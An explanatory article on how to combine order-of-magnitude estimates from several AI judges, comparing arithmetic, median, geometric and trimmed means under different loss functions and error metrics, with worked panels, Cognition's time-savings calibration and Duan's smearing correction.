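# Choosing a rule for combining order-of-magnitude estimates from several AI judges

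## What does it mean for AI judges to be off by factors of ten?

Language models now estimate quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many hours an engineer would have needed for a piece of software, how many attacks a criminal group might attempt in a year, or how many pounds of ants live on Earth. A single such estimate deserves little trust, so researchers often collect several, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, and combine them. Each source of an estimate, whether a whole model or one sample from it, is a *judge*, and the question or case it estimates is an *item*. An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns several estimates of one item into a single estimate. Most familiar rules are averages of some sort. The choice of average matters little when judges roughly agree, but it matters a great deal when they disagree by a factor of ten or more, as AI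 judges can.

### Where the estimates come from

Many of these estimates are durations. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how long one experienced engineer would need to produce each of 7,524 merged pull requests (accepted changes to a shared body of code) without AI. The pull requests came from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The three judges ranked the changes by duration in almost the same order, but they agreed less on the durations themselves. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The method comes from *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In that study, a single judge was typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates and occasionally further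 off. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a similar estimator that the company's customers already use, which is often off by a factor of two to three in either direction.

Other studies have also found that models can order items well but misjudge their scale. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long people would take to complete the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark. Both models ranked the challenges sensibly but consistently overestimated the times. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) found the same problem for whole jobs. It asked a model how long each task in an occupation takes and combined the answers with data on how often workers do each task. The total came to more hours than people work in a week, so the study instead asked the model only which of two tasks takes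 longer.

For a long task in *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's model Fable estimated that it would need 480 minutes and a skilled human would need 240,000. OpenAI's Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for the human, which is about two years of full-time work. Few people will ever time a human on a task that long, and an estimate ten times too high would put it at about twenty years.

The other main source is Fermi problems, questions that one can answer only roughly, by breaking the unknown quantity into parts and guessing each part. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 1,000 such questions, originally written for the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The answer key gives each answer as a power of ten, such as 10¹¹ pounds for the weight of all the ants on Earth, or 10⁶ feet for the length of label needed to wrap enough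 soup cans to fill an Olympic pool.

A less familiar use is risk analysis. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), researchers prompted one model to play five cybersecurity experts and had each estimate how much AI would help an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates of this kind with those of human experts and reports an average gap of under 6% for probabilities. For quantities, the model's figures were often lower, by up to 70%. The larger gap for quantities is perhaps to be expected, since a probability has to lie between 0 and 1 and a count or a cost has no upper limit.

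### Why the errors multiply

The soup can example shows where an error of a factor of ten can come from. Each can has a radius of 2 inches and a height of 6 inches. A sensible judge divides the volume of the pool by the volume of one can, then multiplies by the length of one label. An Olympic pool holds 2,500 cubic metres, or about 88,000 cubic feet. A can takes up 0.044 cubic feet and its label is a little over a foot long, so the answer is about 2 million feet, ignoring the gaps between cans.

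Suppose that a judge doubles the pool's size and also treats the 2-inch radius as a diameter. The first mistake doubles the answer. The second makes each can four times too small, which quadruples the number of cans, but it also halves the length of each label. The final estimate is 2 × 4 × ½ = 4 times too high. Each of these mistakes is a *multiplicative error*, which scales the true value instead of adding a fixed number of feet to it. A single mistake can put an estimate off by a factor of ten. For example, a judge that converts cubic metres to cubic feet using 3.28, the factor for plain metres, instead of 35.3 ends up almost eleven times too low.

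Durations are less obviously multiplicative, because the time for a task is the sum of the times for its steps. But a judge that misjudges how fast the engineer works, or how well the engineer knows the code, gets every step wrong by the same factor. Some evidence also suggests that task length itself follows a multiplicative scale. Liu and colleagues inferred the difficulty of tasks from which AI models could solve them, without using human times, and then compared that difficulty with how long the tasks take people. Each extra unit of difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time, and this relation accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the times.

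Logarithms turn such errors back into ordinary sums, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In base 10 the three soup-can errors of 2, 4 and ½ become +0.30, +0.60 and −0.30, which add up to +0.60, the logarithm of 4. This suggests a natural way to score one estimate, the *log error*:

log error = log₁₀(estimate ÷ truth)

Errors here are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. If a task takes 100 hours, an estimate of 1,000 hours has a log error of +1, and an estimate of 10 hours has a log error of −1. The two errors are the same size on this scale, even though the first estimate is off by 900 hours and the second by only 90. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) scores models on Fermi problems by log error. It counts an answer as correct to the order of magnitude if the log error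 is at most 0.5 in either direction, a factor of about three, and as catastrophic if it is more than 2 in either direction, a factor of 100.

The value used as the truth in that formula is sometimes wrong for Fermi problems. The answer key that Epstein and colleagues used puts the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania at 10¹³. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers 2.85 square centimetres, so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave that answer would get a log error of about +1.6.

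### Why the raw estimates lean to the right

*Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) uses two dice to show how additive effects differ from multiplicative ones. The sums of the two dice range from 2 to 12 and are distributed symmetrically around 7. The products range from 1 to 36, with most of them bunched at the low end. The average product is 12.25, but 23 of the 36 possible rolls give a product below that.

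Something similar happens to an estimate built from many guessed factors. Its logarithm is a sum of many separate errors, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent quantities tends towards the bell curve. The estimate itself then follows a *log-normal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows the bell curve. If the middle of such a distribution is 1,000 and its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, about two thirds of the estimates fall between 100 and 10,000. That range is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, but on the ordinary scale it reaches 900 below the middle and 9,000 above it, so the raw estimates have a long tail to the right.

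The argument depends on there being many factors with independent errors, and a language model's answer to a Fermi problem may meet neither condition. The model might multiply only three numbers, or misread the question and get all of them wrong together. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models. The median absolute log error was 1.86 OOM, the average was 3.65, and the largest was 142. If the log errors had followed a bell curve with that median, their average size would have been at most about 2.2, and an error of 142 would have been about fifty standard deviations from the mean.

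Distributions like this are *heavy-tailed*, meaning they produce extreme values often enough to dominate an ordinary average. The log-normal is heavy-tailed on the ordinary scale, but the errors in this collection were heavy-tailed even after taking logarithms. The log-normal is therefore a useful first approximation of AI judges' errors, but it probably understates how often they make extreme ones.

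### The rules, applied to one panel

For n estimates of one item, the main aggregation rules work as follows.

- The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the estimates divided by n.
- The *median* is the middle estimate after sorting. With an even number of judges it is usually the arithmetic mean of the middle two.
- The *geometric mean* is the nth root of the product of the estimates. Equivalently, it is the average of their logarithms, converted back to the original scale.
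- A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest.
- *Majority vote* takes the most frequent answer. Self-consistency decoding works like this: one model answers the same question several times, and the commonest final answer wins.

Any rule can also be applied to the logarithms of the estimates and the result converted back. This is *log-space pooling*, and the geometric mean is its simplest case. Taking logarithms does not change the order of the estimates, so the median stays the same when the number of judges is odd. When the number is even, the median can shift a little because it averages the middle two estimates. If those are 800 and 3,000, their arithmetic mean is 1,900 and their geometric mean is about 1,550.

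The choice of combining rule often makes little difference. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021), a blog post, gives five people's guesses at the population of Chile: 10, 20, 20, 30 and 35 million. The arithmetic mean is 23 million, the geometric mean is about 21 million, and the median and the majority vote are both 20 million. The real figure is around 18 million. The rules give similar results here because the highest guess is only three and a half times the lowest.

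Five AI judges might estimate that a task would take a skilled person 200, 500, 800, 3,000 and 400,000 minutes, respectively. The last estimate is extreme, though not much larger than the figures in *AgentTime*.

| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 404,500 ÷ 5 | 80,900 |
| Median | third of the five in order | 800 |
| Geometric mean | logarithms 2.301, 2.699, 2.903, 3.477 and 5.602, average 3.396 | about 2,490 |
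| Trimmed mean, one estimate off each end | (500 + 800 + 3,000) ÷ 3 | about 1,430 |
| Geometric mean after the same trimming | logarithms 2.699, 2.903 and 3.477, average 3.026 | about 1,060 |
| Majority vote | five different answers | no winner |

Majority vote fails here because it needs at least two judges to give exactly the same number, which happens often on multiple-choice questions but much less often on open-ended quantities. Rounding each estimate to the nearest power of ten can fix this. For example, 500, 800 and 3,000 all become 1,000, which wins with three votes out of five. But the winner then depends on where the boundaries between the powers of ten fall.

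The arithmetic mean is 80,900 minutes, 27 times the second-highest estimate, and 80,000 of those minutes come from the single answer of 400,000. People working with AI judges have not settled on a rule for combining estimates. Epoch AI takes the median of its three models' estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič take the geometric mean, and repeat their team results with the median. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes the arithmetic mean of its five simulated experts' estimates.

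For the panel above, the median estimate of the task's length is under two working days, the geometric mean is about one working week, and the arithmetic mean is eight months. All three use the same answers from the judges, so the hundredfold gap between the shortest and the longest comes entirely from the formula. What does each formula estimate?

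## What does each rule estimate, and which errors does it count as costly?

Each rule gives the best single answer under one way of measuring error. A *loss function* is a formula for the penalty for giving one answer when the truth is another. The penalty is zero for an exact answer and grows with the error, which can be measured in several ways. For a task that takes 1,000 minutes, answers of 100 and 1,900 are equally bad if the penalty depends on the difference in minutes, but 100 is far worse if it depends on the ratio of the answer to the truth.

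*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general theory of point forecasts, which are single-number predictions of an uncertain quantity. Gneiting objects to the common practice of asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it with whatever error measure is customary. Gneiting argues that the forecaster should either know the loss function in advance or know which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or the median.

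Prompts to AI judges often don't specify which quantity to estimate. "How many hours would an engineer need?" could mean the typical duration, the average over many engineers, or the most likely duration, and these differ when durations have a long right tail. A panel could easily include one judge that reports something like a mean and another that reports something like a median, and no formula can separate them afterwards.

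### The best answer under each loss

If the truth is equally likely to be any of the five estimates from the previous section (200, 500, 800, 3,000 and 400,000 minutes), the best answer, a, is the value with the smallest total loss over the five.

Under squared error, the loss for an answer a and a possible truth x is (a − x)². As a increases, the total loss over n estimates changes at the rate

2(a − x₁) + 2(a − x₂) + … + 2(a − xₙ) = 2 × (n × a − sum of the estimates).

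The total squared error falls as the answer a rises toward the arithmetic mean of the estimates (their sum divided by n) and grows once a passes it, so the mean gives the smallest total. Squaring also gives the estimate of 400,000 minutes a large influence on the result. That estimate is 399,200 minutes from an answer of 800, and the square of that distance is about 33,000 times the square of the next-largest distance.

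Under absolute error, |a − x|, the answer a that minimizes the total loss is the median, which is 800 here. If a moves from 500 to 501, it gets one minute farther from the two lowest estimates and one minute closer to the other three, so the total loss falls by one. The total keeps falling until a reaches 800. Beyond that, three estimates lie below a and only two above, so the total rises. The median would still be 800 if the highest estimate were 4,000 or 4 million.

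Squared log error, (log a − log x)², is squared error applied to logarithms instead of the raw numbers. By the same steps as before, log a must be the average of the logarithms, and converting back gives the geometric mean. Tofallis (2021) proved in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that a regression model that minimises squared log errors also predicts the geometric mean.

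Right-or-wrong scoring gives an exact answer no penalty and every other answer a penalty of 1, so the best answer is the majority vote, the value that matches the most estimates. Gneiting also considers a version that accepts any answer within a fixed margin of the true value, which still works when no two estimates match exactly. The best answer is then the midpoint of the window, extending one margin to each side, that contains the most probability.

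The margin can be a factor instead of a fixed number of minutes. Gneiting cites researchers in survival analysis who would accept a predicted lifetime of two months if the patient died after one to four months, a factor of two either way. With that margin, the best answer for the panel is 400 minutes, which covers the estimates of 200, 500 and 800. With a factor of four, any answer from 750 to 800 covers everything except the highest estimate. Fortuna and Bertalanič use a "correct to the order of magnitude" score, which allows a factor of about three.

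*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme to describe crowds of language models. It raises the distance between the combined answer and each estimate to some power, then adds up the results. Minimizing this sum gives the median when the power is one and the arithmetic mean when it is two. Trimmed means have no loss function this simple, but they estimate the mean of the distribution without its tails. Trimming nothing gives the arithmetic mean, and trimming everything except the middle gives the median.

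### How far apart the answers are

Kolassa, in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*, points out that squared and absolute error call for the same answer only when the distribution is symmetric. For a log-normal distribution the two answers differ. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the quantity, then

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

mode = exp(μ − σ²)

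The geometric mean of the distribution equals its median because the logarithms are symmetric around μ. The ordinary mean is higher because of the long right tail.

The ratio of the mean to the median is exp(σ²/2), so it depends only on the spread, σ. One order of magnitude is about 2.3 natural-log units, so a spread of 0.5 OOM means σ ≈ 1.15.

| Spread (one standard deviation) | Mean ÷ median | Share of estimates below the mean | Mode ÷ median |
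|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 OOM, a factor of 2 | 1.3 | 64% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 OOM, a factor of 3.2 | 1.9 | 72% | 0.27 |
| 1 OOM, a factor of 10 | 14 | 88% | 0.005 |

The ratio of the mean to the median grows exponentially with the square of the spread. Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 OOM raises the ratio to its fourth power, and at 1.5 OOM the mean is about 390 times the median. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) plots a log-normal example with a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5, which corresponds to a spread of just under 0.5 OOM. Many panels of AI judges have a larger spread than that.

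The ratio's meaning for a panel depends on why the judges disagree. One possibility is that the quantity is fixed and the judges' log errors scatter symmetrically around zero. As the panel grows, the median and the geometric mean converge to the true value, while the arithmetic mean converges to the true value multiplied by the ratio in the table. At a spread of 1 OOM, that limit is 14 times too high, and adding judges does not correct the error.

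The judges' spread may instead reflect uncertainty in the quantity, for example because a task may or may not contain a bug that takes months to find. Then the arithmetic mean estimates the expected duration, which is what matters for totals and budgets, and the median is too low for that purpose. In real panels the spread probably has both causes, and we can't tell from the five numbers alone how much comes from each.

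The log-normal fits people's estimates fairly well. In *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 54 estimation tasks from four experiments and found that a log-normal fitted the estimates better than a bell curve did for most of them. But the language models' errors in the previous section were heavy-tailed even after taking logarithms, which would make the true ratios larger than those in the table. Some distributions with heavier tails than the log-normal have no finite mean, and the arithmetic mean of estimates drawn from one of these does not converge, however many judges are added.

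### Changes of unit, logarithms and inverse ratios

If the five judges answer in hours instead of minutes, every estimate shrinks by a factor of 60, and so do the arithmetic mean, the median, the geometric mean and the trimmed mean. The result of a majority vote on answers rounded to powers of ten can change by a different factor. In minutes, the winner was 1,000. In hours, the five estimates are about 3.3, 8.3, 13.3, 50 and 6,667. The first three round to 10, so the winner is 10 hours, or 600 minutes, which is 40% lower even though only the unit changed.

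Averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting back gives the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean. Using logarithms also changes the median when the number of judges is even. The ordinary median is then the arithmetic mean of the middle two estimates, and the log-space median is their geometric mean. Absolute error doesn't favor either one, because every answer between the middle two estimates has the same total loss. If those two estimates differ by a factor of ten, the ordinary median is 1.7 times the log-space median, and if they differ by a factor of 100, it is five times as high. The log-space median is the more natural choice for multiplicative errors, because it differs from both middle estimates by the same factor.

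The arithmetic mean of a ratio depends on which quantity is the numerator. Suppose three judges estimate how many times faster an engineer works with AI, and they answer 2, 4 and 16. The arithmetic mean is a speed-up of 7.3. If they had instead estimated the share of the original time that the work now takes, their answers would have been 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The arithmetic mean of those shares is 0.27, which implies a speed-up of only 3.7. Either way, the geometric mean gives a speed-up of 5.04 and the median gives 4.

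Computer scientists ran into this problem when they compared machines by running the same programs on each. The textbook section *Choosing the Right Mean* gives an example with two computers, A and B. When every running time is expressed as a multiple of A's, the arithmetic mean makes A 5.05 times faster than B. When B is the reference, B comes out 5.05 times faster than A. These figures arise if A is ten times faster on one program and ten times slower on another, since 10 and 0.1 average 5.05. The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, a tie. Fleming and Wallace, in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results like these. But machines that tie on the geometric mean can still differ in the sum of their running times, and so in how long they take to finish all the programs.

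Another advantage of the geometric mean over the median is that the ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose three judges estimate that a task takes a person 10, 20 and 30 hours, and an AI 2, 1 and 5 hours, respectively. Dividing the median human time by the median AI time gives a speed-up of 20 ÷ 2 = 10, but the median of the judges' own ratios (5, 20 and 6) is 6. With geometric means, both methods give 8.4. A team that publishes durations and speed-ups side by side would avoid some confusing tables by using the geometric mean for all of them.

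### How the accuracy metric can decide the winner

Researchers who compare aggregation rules need a way to score them, and a score is a loss function too. A common choice is the *normalised error*:

normalised error = |estimate − truth| ÷ truth

Forecasters multiply the absolute relative error by 100 and call it the absolute percentage error, and software researchers call its average the mean magnitude of relative error. Gneiting collected three surveys of businesses and organisations from 1995 to 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

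Normalised error treats high and low answers differently. An estimate cannot go below zero, so the normalised error of an underestimate never exceeds 1, but an overestimate has no such limit. An answer ten times too low scores 0.9, and an answer ten times too high scores 9. An answer of zero scores exactly 1 on every item. Armstrong and Collopy, in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, listed the heavier penalty on high forecasts as a disadvantage.

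So zero beats any estimate that is more than double the truth. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models how many marbles, coins or sweets fit in various containers. Each model's most probable answer scored worse, on average, than zero would have.

The best answer under normalised error is correspondingly low. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) showed that minimising this error is the same as minimising absolute error with more weight on cases whose true values are smaller. The best answer is therefore a median weighted towards small values.

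In the panel of five, the estimate of 200 has a weight of 1/200, more than the other four weights combined. If the truth is equally likely to be any of the five estimates, the best answer under normalised error is 200, the lowest of them, with an average score of 0.66. The median scores 1.07, slightly worse than answering zero.

Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) show in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)* that, when the effort on a software project follows a log-normal distribution, normalised error is a fair score for estimates of the most likely effort (the mode) but not for estimates of the median or the mean. The last column of the table above shows how far apart these are. With a spread of 1 OOM, a judge would minimise its expected normalised error by dividing its median estimate by 200. Even with a spread of 0.5 OOM, the median has an expected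 score of about 1.46, which is worse than the score of 1 for an estimate of zero.

Gneiting's simulation shows how badly the choice of error measure can mislead a comparison of forecasters. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. The statistician knows how the price behaves and always forecasts its true mean, the optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest average normalised error, about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

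Gneiting then adds a forecaster who tailors each answer to the score in use. Under normalised error, that forecaster answers 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00, the best of all. The pessimist also beats the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the statistician reports the mean, while the median minimises expected absolute error. A forecaster who has the same information as the statistician but reports the median scores 0.86.

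The panel of five can show the same effect on the aggregation rules. Suppose the task actually takes 30,000 minutes, about three months of work.

| Answer | Normalised error | Absolute log error | Squared error, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | infinite | 900 |
| Median, 800 | 0.97 | 1.57 | 853 |
| Geometric mean, 2,490 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 757 |
| Arithmetic mean, 80,900 | 1.70 | 0.43 | 2,591 |

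By normalised error, the arithmetic mean is the worst answer, worse than answering zero. By absolute log error it is easily the best, because it is 2.7 times too high and the geometric mean is 12 times too low. The metrics disagree because their thresholds differ. Of 2,490 and 80,900, the lower answer has the smaller normalised error until the truth passes their arithmetic midpoint, about 41,700. It has the smaller absolute log error only until the truth passes their geometric midpoint, about 14,200. When the truth lies between those midpoints, the better answer depends on the metric.

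Log error seems better for most studies of order-of-magnitude estimates because it penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally. Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?*, chose it for that reason and avoided the mean magnitude of relative error. Tofallis adds that choosing prediction methods by percentage error systematically favors those that forecast too low, and that using the log of the ratio of forecast to actual value avoids this bias.

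Log error is undefined when the estimate or the true value is zero. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models predicted how many people would complete various academic programmes, and the true count was zero in 209 of 608 cases. The paper therefore uses the logarithm of (1 + prediction) ÷ (1 + truth). This is sensible for counts of people but awkward for durations, because the result depends on the unit. An estimate of 10 hours for a 1-hour task has an error of 0.74 OOM when calculated in hours and 0.99 OOM when calculated in minutes.

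Some comparisons ignore the size of errors and count how often one rule is closer to the truth than another. Almaatouq and colleagues measure success this way and note that it differs from comparing average squared errors. A rule can be closer on most items and still have the higher average loss if it is much further off on the few others.

On a single item, squared error and normalised error always rank the answers in the same order, since both depend only on the distance from the truth. Their rankings can differ over a set of items of different sizes. An estimate of 33,000 minutes for a 30,000-minute task has the same squared error as an estimate of 3,010 minutes for a 10-minute task, though the first is 10% too high and the second is 301 times the true value. Averaged over many items, squared error mostly measures error on the longest tasks. This makes it a poor test of whether a judge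 understands tasks in general, but it might suit someone who has to pay for all of them.

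## When is the arithmetic mean the right rule?

The best case for the arithmetic mean starts with totals. Someone who pays for a list of tasks cares about the total, which is always the number of tasks times their arithmetic mean. No other average has this property. For example, 100 tasks with a median length of 2 hours could add up to 200 hours or 2,000. A company that sells a coding agent ran into this problem when it tried to count the hours its agent had saved.

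### Adding up hours

Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin, asked 126 users to estimate how long 258 of their own Devin sessions would have taken them without it. It used 25 of the sessions to develop its estimator and the other 233 to test it. The estimator's raw answers were consistently too low, so the company fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two sets of figures, which gives

h = 2.28 × m^0.923

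where m is the model's estimate in hours and h is the calibrated one. A model estimate of 1 hour becomes 2.28 hours, and an estimate of 10 hours becomes about 19. The exponent is close to one, and a plain multiplier of 2.08 did almost as well.

Even after this correction, the users' total was 1.4 times the calibrated total. Cognition expected a gap and explains it with a simplified estimator that is off by a factor of two, equally often in either direction. When that estimator predicts 2 hours, the true time is equally likely to be 1 hour or 4 hours. These errors cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the average of the two times is 2.5 hours, which is 25% above the prediction. Over 1,000 such sessions, the predictions add up to 2,000 hours and the true times to about 2,500. With more sessions, the percentage shortfall varies less but doesn't shrink.

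Cognition also writes that individual errors cancel as sessions accumulate, so the total converges on what the users reported. That is true of the average log error, but the company's own figure of 1.4 shows that it is not true of the hours. Cognition deliberately left the gap uncorrected to keep its estimate conservative, which is sensible for a vendor measuring the value of its own product. A customer planning staffing from the same numbers would have to add the 40% back.

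*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models*, a 2022 paper, contains a short proof that if log errors average zero, the average ratio of truth to estimate is at least 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. The shape affects only how far the estimates fall short. Cognition reports that around half of its estimates fell within a factor of two of the users' figures. A log-normal with that much spread has a mean about 1.7 times its median, more than the actual gap of 1.4. Perhaps the errors have thinner tails than a log-normal, or the few longest sessions, which weigh heavily in any total, happened to come out low.

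Epoch AI also adds up log-scale estimates, summing its medians for each contributor by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days came to 24 hours of estimated work or more, up from 2% a year earlier. If those medians are unbiased on the log scale, the daily totals are too low. But judges can also overestimate. When METR checked its judge against 34 human estimates, the judge's figure was higher in most cases. A bias like that could easily outweigh the shortfall from summing, so a team has to check whether its judges are biased on the log scale before it corrects for the spread of their errors.

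The arithmetic mean also keeps estimates for the parts of a project consistent with the estimate for the whole. Suppose one judge estimates 10 hours for design and 40 for coding, and another estimates 40 for design and 10 for coding. Both judges' estimates total 50 hours. The arithmetic means are 25 and 25, which add up to 50. The geometric means are 20 and 20, which add up to 40, less than either judge's total.

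*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, makes the same argument about probabilities. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the probabilities gives each event one third. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One reader suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The author replied that the answer for one event would then depend on whether anybody had asked about the other two.

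### Deciding by expected value

Totals matter for decisions about many items, but a similar argument applies to a single bet. Suppose you can take either 10 for certain or a gamble that pays 500 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%.

The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 0.0505 × 500 = 25.25, which is more than the certain 10. The usual log-space alternative for probabilities is the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1:9 and 1:999, and their geometric mean is 1:√(9 × 999), or about 1:95, which is a probability of 1.04%. The gamble is then worth 5.2, which is less than the certain 10.

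The two rules move much further apart if the second expert gives a smaller number.

| Second expert's estimate | Gamble's value, arithmetic mean | Gamble's value, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 25.00 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 25.00 | 0 |

If the second expert's estimate is one in a billion, the geometric mean would make the gamble a bad one even for a prize of 500,000. That seems wrong if there is an even chance that the first expert is the one who understands the situation. Half of a 10% chance at 500 is already worth 25, whatever the second expert believes.

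One argument against the arithmetic mean is that it barely changes whether an expert says 0.1% or one in a billion. An expert who says one in a billion, and would bet accordingly, presumably has strong evidence, and the mean discards most of it. I would not want to lose that evidence from a careful expert. But a number that small can also come from a calculation that leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong, in which case there is little evidence to lose. Pooling in log odds has done well on real forecasting questions, as a later section explains, but a good average score across many questions doesn't determine which bet to take on a single one.

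The arithmetic mean of the experts' numbers does not always give the right expected value. Suppose that the 10% and the 0.1% are estimates of the chance that an institution closes in any given year, and that you care about how many more years it will last. The first figure implies an expected life of 10 years and the second implies 1,000, so the average is 505 years. Averaging the probabilities first gives 5.05% a year, which implies an expected life of about 20 years. A reader's comment under *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests a rule of thumb of working out which quantity you care about, averaging on its natural scale and then converting back.

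This rule settles which average to use for the speed-ups of 2, 4 and 16 in the previous section. A team that wants to know how long its work will take with AI is estimating hours, so it should average the shares of time, which gives a speed-up of 3.7, rather than the speed-ups, which gives 7.3.

### Two readings of one disagreement

Whether to trust the arithmetic mean in these examples depends on why the judges disagree. Their estimates may all be noisy measurements of the same true value. In that case, the team should pool them in log space, because the arithmetic mean would tend to be too high.

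On the other reading, the judges have made different assumptions, exactly one set is right, and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives this as its main case for the arithmetic mean. If one expert is well calibrated, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which expert that is, then the truth is in effect a random draw from the estimates, so its expected value is their arithmetic mean.

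Suppose five judges estimate a task at 200, 500, 800, 3,000 and 400,000 minutes. Perhaps the first four assumed that the engineer could use an existing library, and the fifth assumed that the engineer would have to write one. If nobody knows whether the library exists, 400,000 minutes is a real possibility, and a budget should account for it. But the five judges represent only two assumptions, and the second doesn't necessarily deserve a weight of one fifth. A team could average the four lower estimates in log space, which gives about 700 minutes, and then take an arithmetic mean of 700 and 400,000 weighted by how likely each assumption is. If the chance of having to write the library is 20%, the expected time is about 80,600 minutes. If the chance is 1%, it is about 4,700.

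The fifth judge may also have made a mistake. For example, if it answered in seconds instead of minutes, its estimate should have been about 6,700 minutes, and 400,000 does not belong in any average.

One reader objected to the post with a lottery example in which nine people out of ten put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied that people could give the same ten estimates when asked for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a particular sequence. Nine people calculate how rarely a sequence of that length would turn up by chance, while the tenth looks it up in a database and finds it in every known variant of SARS-CoV-2. Averaging is foolish for the lottery and fairly sensible for the virus, even though the estimates are identical.

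Sometimes no average is right. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent pieces of evidence against a claim, and each end up at 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, and the right answer is 10%. The post acknowledges this and recommends averaging only as a quick heuristic.

One of the post's arguments for averaging probabilities is much weaker for durations and counts. A probability can't exceed 1, so one unreliable expert in a group of ten can raise the average by at most ten percentage points. Log odds have no limit, so one absurd answer can change the log-odds average by any amount. The situation is nearly reversed for estimates in hours, where one absurdly high answer moves the arithmetic mean far more than the geometric mean. People who favour the arithmetic mean for probabilities could therefore reasonably oppose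 it for order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Getting a mean without averaging the raw estimates

A team may think that its judges' disagreement is noise and still need a total. It can then pool in log space and convert the result into a mean afterwards. If the truth is log-normally distributed around the pooled estimate, the conversion is

expected truth = pooled estimate × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of truth ÷ pooled estimate. This is the mean-to-median ratio from the previous section, now used as a correction. For example, a σ of 0.82 gives a factor of 1.4, the size of Cognition's gap. With that factor, the geometric mean of 2,490 minutes for the panel of five becomes about 3,500.

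The formula depends on the log-normal assumption. Duan (1983) proposed the *smearing estimate*, which does without it and works as follows:

1. Collect items for which the truth is known, and calculate the pooled estimate for each.
2. Take the natural logarithm of truth ÷ pooled estimate for each item. These are the residuals.
3. Convert each residual back by exponentiating it, and take the arithmetic mean of the results.
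4. Multiply every new pooled estimate by that mean.

Steps 2 and 3 undo each other here, so the smearing factor is the average ratio of truth to estimate. In Cognition's simplified example, the ratios are ½ and 2, which average 1.25. Duan called the method a "low-premium insurance policy" against wrong assumptions about the distribution, and found on medical spending data that it can beat the formula even when the assumption nearly holds.

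Hydrologists have the same problem when they estimate how much sediment a river carries. In a worked example in *Suspended-Sediment Database Daily Values of Suspended Sediment and Ancillary Data*, the US Geological Survey fits a line on logarithmic scales to seven paired measurements of streamflow and sediment, then uses it to predict the sediment for each of 14 days. The variance of the residuals, σ², is 0.3465, so the log-normal factor is 1.19. The seven exponentiated residuals sum to 8.0365, so the smearing factor is 8.0365 ÷ 7, or 1.15.

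| Method | Total over 14 days, metric tons |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4,572 |
| Log-normal factor, exp(σ²/2) | about 5,440 |
| Smearing | about 5,250 |
| Exactly unbiased estimator | 5,254 |

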